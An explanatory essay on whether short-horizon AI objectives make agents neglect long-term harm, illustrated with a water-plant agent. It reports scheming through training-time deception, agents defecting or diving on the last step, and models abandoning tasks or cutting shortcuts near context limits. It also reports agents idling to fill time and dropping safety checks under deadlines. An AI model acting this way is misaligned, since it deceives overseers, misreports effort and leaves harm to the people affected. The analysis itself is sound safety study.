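# Whether myopic AI objectives entail neglect of long-term consequences

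## What does it mean for an AI objective to be short-sighted?

In AI research, myopia is an agent's tendency to act for the near future and disregard the far future. In an entry on the term in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety work appears, Dakara, abramdemski and others describe the extreme case as an agent that considers only immediate rewards. Some researchers would like to build roughly this kind of agent deliberately, because an agent with nothing to gain in the long term has little reason to scheme for it. Others worry about the damage such an agent might leave behind. Both groups use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

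### An agent that runs a water plant

*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a real drinking-water treatment plant where actions can have delayed effects. The plant draws water from a river and adds chemicals in a mixing tank to make dissolved solids clump together. A filter membrane then catches the clumps, and several times a day the plant reverses the flow to clean it. The chemical dose, which typically changes no more than once a day, alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes. Too high a dose can also make the filter less efficient over months.

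A software agent could run such a plant. Every ten minutes it reads the sensors for pressure, flow, temperature and cloudiness. These readings make up the *state*, the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose what to do. (Strictly, the state should include everything that affects what happens next, but no plant's sensors measure all of that. For example, they don't detect the snow upstream that will melt into the river in spring.) The agent then picks an *action*, such as raising the dose or starting a cleaning cycle. Ten minutes later it receives a *reward*, a single number that might add points for clean water delivered and subtract points for chemicals and breakdowns. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and learning means adjusting the policy so that the rewards go up.

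Each run, called an *episode*, lasts 144 steps and ends at midnight, when a new one begins with a fresh score. The *return* is the sum of rewards that training is meant to increase. Since nobody knows the return in advance, most methods estimate it. A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a given state, and a *Q-value* estimates the return to expect from taking a given action in that state. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply choose the available action with the highest one. Its choices therefore depend heavily on which rewards the return includes and how much weight each gets.

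### Discounting and time limits

The usual way to favour the near future is gradual. The designer picks a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weight of reward by γ once for every step of delay. If R(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at step t, the discounted return is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

The next reward counts in full, and a reward 50 steps after it is weighted by γ⁵⁰, where γ is the discount factor. That weight is about 0.5% when γ = 0.9 and about 60% when γ = 0.99, roughly a hundred times as large. When γ = 0, the agent counts only the next reward, and textbooks call it myopic. Such an agent does as well as any other when actions affect only the next reward.

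A hard time limit works differently. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return for an episode that must end at step T as

G(t, T) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1)·R(T)

and there the sum stops. Because it has a fixed number of terms it cannot grow without bound, so the designer may set γ to 1 and drop discounting altogether, though many keep γ a little below 1 anyway to give priority to early rewards. For the plant agent at the start of its day, the weights come out like this:

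| Delay after the next reward | γ = 0.9, no limit | γ = 0.99, no limit | γ = 1, limit at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 steps (8 hours 20 minutes) | 0.5% | 60% | 100% |
| 150 steps (25 hours) | 0.00001% | 22% | 0 |
| 4,320 steps (30 days) | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

Discounting can reduce the weight of a distant penalty to almost 0, but a large enough disaster still counts, whereas a penalty past a time limit has no weight whatever its size. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a penalty of 200 points 50 steps away weighs about as much as one point now. In practice, the difference between discounting and a time limit can be very small. If each step lasts ten minutes and γ is 0.99, a penalty 30 days away would have to be about 7 × 10¹⁸ points to weigh as much as one point now. For a reward at that distance to keep even half its weight, γ would have to be about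 0.99984.

A fixed time limit also gets closer as the day passes. Discounting weights future rewards the same way at every hour, but with a midnight limit, the return covers 24 hours at the start of the day and ten minutes at 23:50. Suppose, with invented figures, that a heavy dose earns 2 points on the next step where a normal dose earns 1, but also clogs the filter and loses 3 points 50 steps later. With everything else equal, the normal dose has a Q-value of 1. The heavy dose has a Q-value of about 1.98 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.2 at γ = 0.99, so the first agent doses heavily and the second does not. With γ = 1 and a midnight limit, the heavy dose is worth −1 in the morning but 2 after about half past three in the afternoon, because the loss from clogging then counts toward the next day's score.

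People who work with discounting often use 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, as a rough time scale. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives its rewards about the same total weight as one that counts 10 steps in full and ignores the rest, and with γ = 0.99 the equivalent is about 100 steps. For the plant, 10 steps take 100 minutes and 100 steps take nearly 17 hours. Roughly a third of the total weight still lies beyond this point. The time covered also depends on the length of a step. The sensors that Janjua and colleagues worked with report once a second, and at that pace the scale for γ = 0.99 is less than two minutes.

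Training an agent in day-long runs that reset at midnight also doesn't determine whether its objective ends at midnight. Pardo and colleagues point out that trainers often cut experience into short runs only to show the agent more varied situations, while the task itself goes on indefinitely. In that case, they recommend adding an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cut, so that the return extends past it.

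### Three things called myopia

A person may be short-sighted because the future does not matter to them, because they cannot picture it, or because they do not stop to think. In writing about AI, the meaning of "myopia" also shifts among these. The wiki entry by Dakara and abramdemski, for instance, defines it as short-sightedness "in planning and decision-making processes", then mentions both a limited scope in time and a focus on immediate reward.

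The *objective horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count toward what the agent is trying to achieve. "Myopic objective" properly means an objective with a short horizon of this kind. Discount factors and time limits affect this horizon, at least in the training signal.

The *predictive horizon* is how far into the future the agent can forecast the results of its actions. It can exist without any objective for the plant, as it nearly does in the system that Janjua and colleagues built. That system learned to estimate discounted sums of future sensor readings, using the same mathematics as a value function but with a reading such as membrane pressure in place of reward. It did not act on these forecasts. They also did not extend to next season's filters. In the longest-range test, a 100-step prediction reached 1,000 seconds ahead, about 17 minutes, and the data did not include the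 weather that drives the river. An agent could also have γ very close to 1 and forecasts that fail after an hour. It would give full weight to a filter ruined next season if it could predict the damage, but its forecasts would not reach that far.

*Planning depth* is how many steps of possible actions the agent searches through before it chooses. The plant agent might try every sequence of six actions on a simulated plant, which is a search one hour deep. It might instead search a single step and still act for the long run, because a good Q-value already summarizes an action's long-run results in one number. Searching deeper also doesn't lengthen the objective. If the objective ends at midnight, an agent could search all 144 steps until then and still ignore anything that happens afterward when it compares its options.

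Much of the disagreement about myopic agents comes from confusing an agent's objective horizon with its predictive horizon. A critic who expects such an agent to ruin the filters may be right about its objective horizon, while someone who replies that the agent can foresee the ruin may also be right about its predictive horizon.

### What training rewards and what the agent comes to want

So far, "objective" has meant the return, a formula that designers write down. The agent itself is usually a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody writes an aim into those. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, stresses that this leaves open what internal objectives, if any, the process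 creates. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the weak points of short-sighted agents, uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. It likewise separates myopic training from myopic cognition. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and the essay says it is unclear what exactly myopic cognition would be.

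An agent that runs a water plant and scores well day after day may have come to pursue the reward it collects by midnight. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a narrower possibility, that the agent pursues only the return credited to its current action. Or it may pursue clean water today, clean water on any day, or low membrane pressure for its own sake. Training can distinguish between these aims only in situations where they lead to different scores. In a simple example from *Scheming AIs*, an agent is rewarded for collecting gold coins and never encounters any other gold object. An agent that pursues coins will then do as well as one that pursues gold in general, however strict the training.

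The strictness of training matters when short-term and long-term aims do conflict. An agent that gives up points today to protect the filter for tomorrow scores lower than it could, and training that punishes every small shortfall will tend to remove the habit. Looser training, which *Scheming AIs* describes as having "slack", may leave it in place. Strictness does not prevent a worse possibility, which is that an agent with some aim beyond the episode might collect as much reward as it can today because a good score protects that aim from further changes to its weights. Its behaviour in training would look just like that of an agent interested only in today's reward.

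*Scheming AIs* therefore defines an episode as the span of time that training directly pressures the model to optimise. If the trainers give Monday's dose less credit because a filter clogged on Tuesday, the episode is longer than a day, even if the plant logs each day separately.

Researchers disagree about which goal a trained agent is likely to end up with. *Scheming AIs* finds it natural to expect a goal close to reward on the episode, because such a goal leads to highly rewarded behaviour. *Reward is not the optimization target* strongly disagrees with the common expectation that very capable trained agents will aim at reward, at least when they are trained with the widely used methods that adjust a policy directly. Anders, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, thinks models that seek reward within the episode are the most likely outcome, but says this is not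 obvious and gives moderate odds to some that look beyond the episode. The question is hard to settle by experiment because, as *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains, the telling evidence is how a model would act if it held different beliefs about who is watching and what they reward, and such beliefs are hard to instil.

### Why designers want short horizons

A toy problem in *Open Problems with Myopia* shows the attraction of a short horizon. An agent can press a button to gain 1 point in this episode, but it then loses 10 points in the next. An agent that gives no weight to the next episode presses the button. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later. Deception during training involves the same trade, because the agent sacrifices some of its own aims to behave as its trainers wish, so that it can pursue those aims once they release it. Gathering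 power is similar, since money or access is mostly useful later. An agent that never makes this kind of trade has less reason to deceive or gather power, so the essay looks for agents that reliably press the button. It does find odd exceptions. If the penalty falls on every step after the thousandth, and the agent can't tell which step it is in, it should refrain as soon as it puts more than a 10% chance on being past that point, even though it considers only its own reward.

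But in the button example, whoever comes next starts 10 points down. If the button were a heavy dose of chemicals and the next episode were next month's filters, the trait that a safety researcher hopes for would seem like one that a water company should fear. Must an agent whose objective ends at midnight disregard what happens afterwards? Or can it still look far ahead, and have a reason to act on what it foresees because someone rewards it today for those predicted results?

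## Why would a short horizon lead an agent to neglect later harm?

According to *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post on how AI systems might come to care about the distant future, many people expect trained models to be short-sighted by default, because training gives a model no reward for what happens after an episode. If they are right, the same should hold for damage. Written out for damage, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

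1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected return.
2. Some actions cause harm that arrives after the agent's objective horizon.
3. Avoiding this harm costs the agent some reward now.
4. Nothing that counts toward the return registers the harm.
5. So the agent does not avoid the harm.

*Deferred harm* is harm that results from an action taken within the horizon but occurs after the horizon ends. None of the premises requires the agent to make a mistake or have ill will.

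### A shortcut with a delayed cost

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shortcut earns the water-plant agent 1 point on the next step and causes a harm of 100 points k steps after that. Careful operation earns 0 and harms nothing. The shortcut's Q-value is then

1 − 100·γ^k

and the agent takes the shortcut when this is above 0, that is, when k is greater than ln(100)/ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.9 this happens once k reaches 44, and at γ = 0.99 only once k reaches 459. With no discounting and a limit at midnight, the agent takes the shortcut whenever the harm falls outside the episode, so late in the evening even a short delay is enough.

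Making the harm larger deters the agent from taking the shortcut less than one might expect. The table lists, for each size of harm, the shortest delay at which the agent takes the shortcut.

| Size of the harm | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1, limit at midnight, choice at start of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 steps (7 hours 20 minutes) | 459 steps (3.2 days) | 144 steps (1 day) |
| 1,000 | 66 steps (11 hours) | 688 steps (4.8 days) | 144 steps (1 day) |
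| 1,000,000 | 132 steps (22 hours) | 1,375 steps (9.5 days) | 144 steps (1 day) |

Simulated agents behave this way when they plan to maximize a discounted return. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes an agent that could stay with an instant reward or leave to collect a delayed one. Under one discounting scheme, the agent became more patient over time. It took the instant reward at first and switched to the delayed one only when that reward had gained enough weight. The test used a delayed gain, but discounting reduces the weight of a delayed loss in the same way.

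A discounting agent gives a harm more weight as it gets closer, so it may later want to prevent a harm it had accepted. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 takes the shortcut when the harm is 44 steps off. Twenty steps later, the harm is 24 steps off and counts for about 8 points, so the agent would now give up almost 8 points to prevent it, if it still can. An agent scored only until midnight gives no weight to a harm due the next morning, even as that harm approaches. Irreversible harms are therefore the worst case for a discounting agent, while a hard limit can also lead an agent to neglect harms that would have been easy to repair.

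### The worry in work on side effects

Researchers ran into this problem early, when they tried to stop AI systems from causing unwanted changes in the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed several ways to measure an AI's impact. One is how much evidence an ideal observer would need about the world at a later date, perhaps 50 years on, to tell whether anyone had ever switched the AI on. Measuring impact that far ahead should catch damage that takes decades to appear.

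Later methods usually compared outcomes over much shorter spans, so they missed slow damage. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) considers an agent that will be off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. The method penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, such as staying on. If it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the penalty is only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch then. The penalty would be 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, if the method compared disabling the switch with actual shutdown.

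Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step before the vase lands, it is already going to break, so a penalty that looks back only one step registers no change. They explain that such effects matter because people may want other tasks done in the same environment, and nobody resets it between tasks. Looking further ahead doesn't remove the problem, because a penalty that covers a fixed future window is still open to "delayed impact after that window", as the review *Low impact agency* (2023) points out.

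These works deal with penalties added to an objective, but Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* raises the issue for whole training schemes. A lab may use short conversations to train a model to be harmless, yet it wants the model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. Similarly, no one would accept a short task that poisoned drinking water a century later as a by-product. Carlsmith counts such concerns among the pressures to train AIs that look further ahead, and considers those AIs more likely to scheme.

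### Indifference and displacement

"Neglect" can mean either that an agent is indifferent to what happens after its horizon or that it has a reason to push harms past the horizon, which is displacement.

The formal theory of incentives predicts that an agent will be indifferent to outcomes after a hard time limit. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a test based on causal diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a causal path runs from its action, through that part, to its reward. If the agent's score is final tonight, the state of the filters tomorrow can't affect it, so the agent has no reason to ruin the filters or to spare them.

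Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may systematically affect things it has no incentive to control. Its indifference is safe only where those things are "stable", meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm them. Their example is a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives use as a mallet. A filter membrane is less stable. If a heavy chemical dose produces more water today but weakens the filter for next season, an agent that cares only about water today will regularly weaken the filter.

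Displacement arises when the agent can choose the date of a loss. Suppose the plant needs a cleaning that loses 1 point of output today, and skipping it leads to a repair after midnight that loses 5. Today's return is −1 with the cleaning and 0 without it, so the agent skips the cleaning, and would do so even if the repair lost 5,000. Discounting produces the same preference once the delay is long enough. At γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the 5-point repair if it comes at least 16 steps after the cleaning would have. At γ = 0.99, the delay must be at least 161 steps.

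The agent still does not want the repair. It wants to avoid the cleaning, but doing so leads to the repair and raises the total damage from 1 to 5. An agent that is merely indifferent to later harm will sometimes cause none, but one that can postpone harm will tend to choose plans whose harm comes late. Better search makes this worse because it finds more ways to postpone harm.

### When training reinforces displacement

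An agent can learn to skip the cleaning without understanding any of this. If it scores higher on the days it skips, training makes skipping more likely, whether or not anything in the network represents the repair.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small game in which an agent either cooperates with its future self or defects on each step. Defecting always gains the agent half a point immediately and loses it a full point on the next step. An agent that cooperates forever averages 0 per step, and one that defects forever averages −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0 and trained agents with a simple method that makes well-rewarded actions more probable. These agents almost always learned to defect.

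Krueger and colleagues wanted this result, because they were looking for learners that do not invest in changing their own future circumstances. A news recommender that did so might reshape its users' tastes to make their clicks easier to predict. Their game shows how the same trait can look safe in a recommender but negligent in an agent running a plant.

They also found that agents trained with a short horizon do not always behave short-sightedly. In one variant, they trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's learning rule had γ = 0. An agent that has been cooperating is in a better position when scores are compared, so the selection can favour patience that the learning rule does not reward. Defection mostly returned when they rotated the agents among copies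 of the game, so that each agent's successor inherited the results of its choices.

The experiment suggests that training is likely to produce displacement only if the agent can delay harm and tries doing so often enough for the difference in score to show. The delayed harm must also have no influence on anything that shapes the agent, including any later choice of which version to keep. A company that trains on daily scores but discards every version that wrecked its filters within a month effectively has a horizon longer than a day, though it can still miss damage that takes a year to appear.

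### Where the premises fail

An agent may not base its choices on its return. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values from experience, with γ at 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It could not observe its own previous move, and because it tended to repeat itself, it credited the current move with reward that the previous one had earned. The learning method accidentally produced this behavior, but training data can also produce behavior that isn't based on return. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right. Similarly, a plant agent might learn a habit of gentle dosing that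 happened to score well in training, and keep it on days when a heavy dose would score better.

Some deferred harms also have early signs. An overdose at the water plant, for instance, raises the filter pressure long before the loss of efficiency adds up. If the reward includes a penalty for high pressure, an agent with a one-day horizon has some reason to avoid the overdose. But the penalty has to be larger than the gain from the overdose. If the overdose adds 1 point to the reward and the high pressure subtracts 0.3, the agent still chooses the overdose. The pressure must also remain a reliable sign of the harm. An agent that can lower it in some other way, such as by running extra cleaning cycles, might remove the warning without preventing the wear.

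If acting safely doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the safe and harmful options tie, and the argument gives no reason to expect either one. Such ties are probably less common than they look. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a house to reach a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Closing the door takes one extra step, and with discounting, a reward that arrives one step later is worth 1% less at γ = 0.99 and 10% less at γ = 0.9. A lower discount factor thus makes the broken vase matter less and increases the reward the agent loses by closing the door. Without discounting, and with time to spare, the agent loses nothing by closing the door, so a very small reward for tidiness would be enough to make it do so.

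The most important exception is a reward that already includes a forecast. In Carlsmith's bomb example, the model refuses to help. It could lose reward immediately for a harmful answer, because whoever scores the answer considers the explosion that could follow. The scorer's judgement therefore affects the reward long before any harm occurs. The reply from foresight begins with the separate question of how far such forecasts can be trusted.

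### What "entail" would require

A myopic objective entails neglect only if neglect follows in every possible case. A definition can guarantee this. Dakara and abramdemski, for example, include "disregarding longer-term consequences" in their definition of myopia, so any agent that is myopic in this sense neglects the long term. But then an agent's discount factor or episode length is not enough to show that it is myopic. One would first have to check how it treats later consequences.

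If "myopic" means only that the objective has a short horizon, a myopic objective does not entail neglect of long-term consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia*, the source of the button example, gives a counterexample in which an agent could have the goal, at each moment, of not pressing the button. This objective concerns only the present, yet an agent that pursues it always spares the next episode the 10-point loss. The essay adds that any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted objective, so a short horizon by itself rules out neither careful nor deceptive behaviour, and which one results depends on the content of the objective.

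The four premises support the conclusion that an agent will cause later harm if it acts on its return, taking care reduces its reward, and nothing inside the horizon reflects the harm strongly enough to outweigh that loss. How often this happens depends on the task and on the people who set the reward. Ordinary work seems to offer many opportunities for it, since maintenance, testing and tidying up mostly take effort now and bring benefits later. A designer who scores only today's output creates most of these conditions, even without intending to.

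### Harmful plans that a short horizon rules out

The same short horizon also removes reasons to do harm, which is why some designers want it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that runs indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. It never starts a plan to build new capabilities that would become useful only after more than N steps. This makes its actions easier for people to oversee, and they could exploit this weakness in an open conflict with it. Errors in how the reward function values far-future events also have no immediate effect on safety, because the agent gives those events no weight.

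That last advantage also has a drawback. An agent unaffected by wrong views of the far future is also unaffected by correct ones, so designers cannot protect next year's filters by adding a penalty that falls next year. A short horizon removes the agent's motive for harm that requires an investment, but it does nothing to discourage harm that is a by-product of today's work, which requires no investment.

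## What do agents do when an episode is about to end?

As a time limit approaches, more of the consequences of an agent's actions come too late to affect its score. To study how this changes behaviour, Pardo and colleagues trained simulated agents on tasks with a time limit and gave some of them the time remaining as an extra input.

### A jump on the last step

Their simplest task, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. B is a trap with no exit, and every step there costs 1 point. If the agent jumps with n steps left, counting the jump itself, its return is

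1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n

A jump loses 8 points with ten steps left, breaks even with two left, and gains a point with one left. The best policy is to stay put until the final step and then jump, and an agent that knows the current time step can learn this.

In a 100-step episode, the agent avoids the trap on the first 99 steps but not on the last. An observer who stopped watching at step 99 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent is careful.

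Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, robots that knew the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the limit. The dive gains a little distance, but the robot would fall if the episode continued. Robots that didn't know the remaining time did not learn to dive.

### Overtaking near the exit

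In the Queue of Cars problem, the agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. On each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. A collision ends the episode. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

Take a car one slot from the exit. With one step left, staying in the queue succeeds with probability 0.5 and overtaking with probability 0.8, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, a car that fails to advance but does not crash gets a second try, and on that try it will overtake. The chances of reaching the exit are then

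- queue first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
- overtake first: 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

so the agent should queue first. More time makes patience more attractive:

| Steps left | Exit reached if it queues first | Exit reached if it overtakes first | Chance of a crash under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 2.5% |

The agent that Pardo and colleagues trained with a clock learned to adapt in this way to the remaining time and its distance from the exit.

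A designer can prevent this kind of rush by penalizing crashes enough. If a crash also lost the agent C points, overtaking on the last step would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 × C, which is less than 0.5 when C is above 3. This penalty works because the crash happens inside the episode. A penalty for time spent in the trap would not deter an agent that jumps on the last step, because the episode ends before the penalty applies.

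### Agents without a clock

To an agent that cannot tell the time, the first and last steps of the Last Moment problem look identical, so it has to behave the same way on both. In an episode of three or more steps, any fixed chance of jumping loses points on average. A jump two steps too early costs a point, and the agent is at least as likely to make that mistake as to jump on the last step and gain one. Its best policy is never to jump. (With only two steps, jumping on the toss of a coin would earn a quarter of a point on average.)

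An agent can also take more risks if designers hide the clock from it. Suppose the car is equally likely to reach the last slot with one or two steps left. If the agent knows which, it reaches the exit 85% of the time and crashes 7.5% of the time. If it doesn't know, its best policy is always to overtake, and it reaches the exit 84% of the time and crashes 10.5% of the time.

Lacking a clock also harms training. In another task, the agent has three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid, worth 50 and 20 points. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying put, so an agent too far from both goals should stay where it is. Agents without a clock set off for the nearest goal anyway and lost 3 points. They had learned by a common method that estimates the value of a cell partly from the value of the next one, and they gave each cell a single value however many steps remained. High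 values near the goals therefore spread to cells from which the agent could not arrive in time. By the paper's formula, a cell four moves from the 50-point goal gets a value of about 12, although an agent that heads for the goal from there always runs out of steps. Methods that learn only from complete returns avoid this error, but they still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

On simulated robots, the agents without a clock often did as well as those with one at first, then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often, and similar-looking situations began to produce inconsistent returns. With the discount factor γ at 1, their training often failed completely.

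Hiding the time from an agent may not stop it from anticipating the end of an episode. Pardo and colleagues point out that the agent may be able to infer the time from something else, such as the distance it has covered, and that it can count the steps itself if the limit never changes.

### Ending the episode at random

A designer can also arrange things so that nobody knows which step is the last. Suppose the episode ends after each step with a fixed probability q, whatever the agent does. The next reward is certain, the one after it arrives with probability 1 − q, the one after that with probability (1 − q)², and so on. The expected return is

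R(t+1) + (1 − q)·R(t+2) + (1 − q)²·R(t+3) + …

which is exactly the discounted return with γ = 1 − q. If the designer discounts as well, the two factors multiply. The average episode lasts 1/q steps.

In the Last Moment problem, a jump is now worth 2 − 1/q at every step. This is the earlier formula with the average episode length, 1/q, in place of the number of steps left. If episodes last 100 steps on average, a jump is always worth −98, so the agent never jumps. A jump has positive value only when q is above one half, and then the agent should jump at once.

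Random endings would also stop the water-plant agent from overdosing in the late afternoon. If its day ended at random after 144 steps on average, the heavy dose from the earlier example would be worth about −0.12 at any hour, against 1 for the normal dose. But random endings give distant harm as little weight as ordinary discounting does. A harm 30 days away would keep half its weight only if episodes lasted about 43 days on average, and such episodes would not be short.

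Game theorists call the chance that a game continues the "shadow of the future". They often study it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the game has a chance q of ending after each round, and a player's partner cooperates until the player defects and then always defects, the player averages a total of 3/q points by always cooperating and 4 + 1/q by always defecting. Cooperation therefore scores higher when q is below one half.

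In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of this game with language models. They told the models that each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. The models often discussed this chance when explaining their moves. When the chance was 25% and its opponent had already defected twice, Google's Gemini wrote that it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term".

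### Language models that know the last round

A game with a known last round is closer to the Last Moment problem. Defecting in that round gains points whatever the other player does, and the other player has no chance to retaliate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play such games and told them the total number of rounds in the prompt.

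In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time at the end of such games. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but does not rule out that they fail to reason backward from the last round.

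Other experiments suggest that it matters whether agents know when the episode will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds and saw the current round number but not the total. They cooperated 89–95% of the time through the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when its prompt gave a chance of continuing than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. Smaller models did not respond to the difference. Even the large model seemed to react to the general description of the game, and did not work backwards from the final round.

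The change can also be gradual. An agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) moved slightly away from cooperation in round nine, then in the final round chose what was best for itself alone.

The results of these games show that some models behave well only while doing so can still benefit them later. A sentence in a prompt can be enough to make them change their behaviour near the end, whereas Hopper had to learn its dive from reward. The results don't show that a model ignores harm after an episode, because the harm in these games falls on the other player immediately and only the penalty for causing it disappears at the end.

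### Running out of tokens or time

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window limits how many it can work with at once. Developers sometimes tell agents how much of their budget remains, much as Pardo and colleagues did with their robots. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent reads in one prompt that it will receive a count of its remaining tokens after every step and should plan its token use accordingly.

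The best-known report of corner-cutting near such a limit comes from Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent Devin in 2025 to run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition found that the model took shortcuts and wrapped up early when it seemed to be running out of context, although it had more room than it estimated. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, adds from the same report that the model summarised its work aggressively near the end. These were a product team's observations. People soon began to call the pattern "context anxiety".

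*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross et al., 2026) tested systematically whether models give up on tasks citing a lack of room. Six models were given the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks that takes 2^n − 1 moves with n disks. Every puzzle fitted well within the models' limits, but in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, the model gave up, citing a lack of room. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 11%. When a model's reasoning expressed concern about room, its accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. The study did not vary the limit itself, however, so the concern may partly be a sign that a model was already struggling.

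These models gave up because they misjudged the limit. In the Hanoi experiments, models that expressed worry about the limit overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. When the researchers trained a small model on correct solutions that didn't express this worry, it gave up less often. By contrast, an agent that jumps on the last step of the Last Moment problem has judged the limit correctly, and better estimates would make it jump more reliably.

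A full context window also doesn't always end an episode. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models replace parts of their own history with summaries, and warned them when space was short. With a 64,000-token budget, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the warnings by returning an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised and kept working. Finishing early may have lost Opus some correct answers, since at small budgets it scored lower than when software summarised its history automatically. Some models also summarised long before they needed the space. Unless told to wait until 85% of the budget was used, Opus typically made its first summary at 16% of a 128,000-token budget.

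Agents may also notice a shortage too late. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to the models that had produced them, and asked at each turn how much more budget the task would need or whether it had become impossible. In all 20 model-task pairings, the models underestimated the budget needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that went on to fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth. By then an agent may have few safe options left.

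Having time left can have the opposite effect. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on each task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%, mostly because Fable took as long as the task needed. But of 49 Astra runs on practical tasks that finished on time, Astra was still making progress near the end in only 11. In the others it filled time by rechecking earlier work (24 runs) or sleeping until time was up (14 runs), as one might expect when the instruction is to keep working rather than to finish by a deadline.

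The agents also relied on outside cues, such as timestamps, to track time. When asked how long a finished run had taken, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with these cues and 5.4 without them.

### Deadlines and safety rules

An agent short of time may give up or idle, which wastes work, but a more serious worry is that it will drop its precautions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes how a step or time limit could cause this. An agent with too few steps left for all the required checks must either skip some of them or fail the task. If only finishing the task earns reward, skipping checks is the better choice for the same reason that overtaking is in the Queue of Cars.

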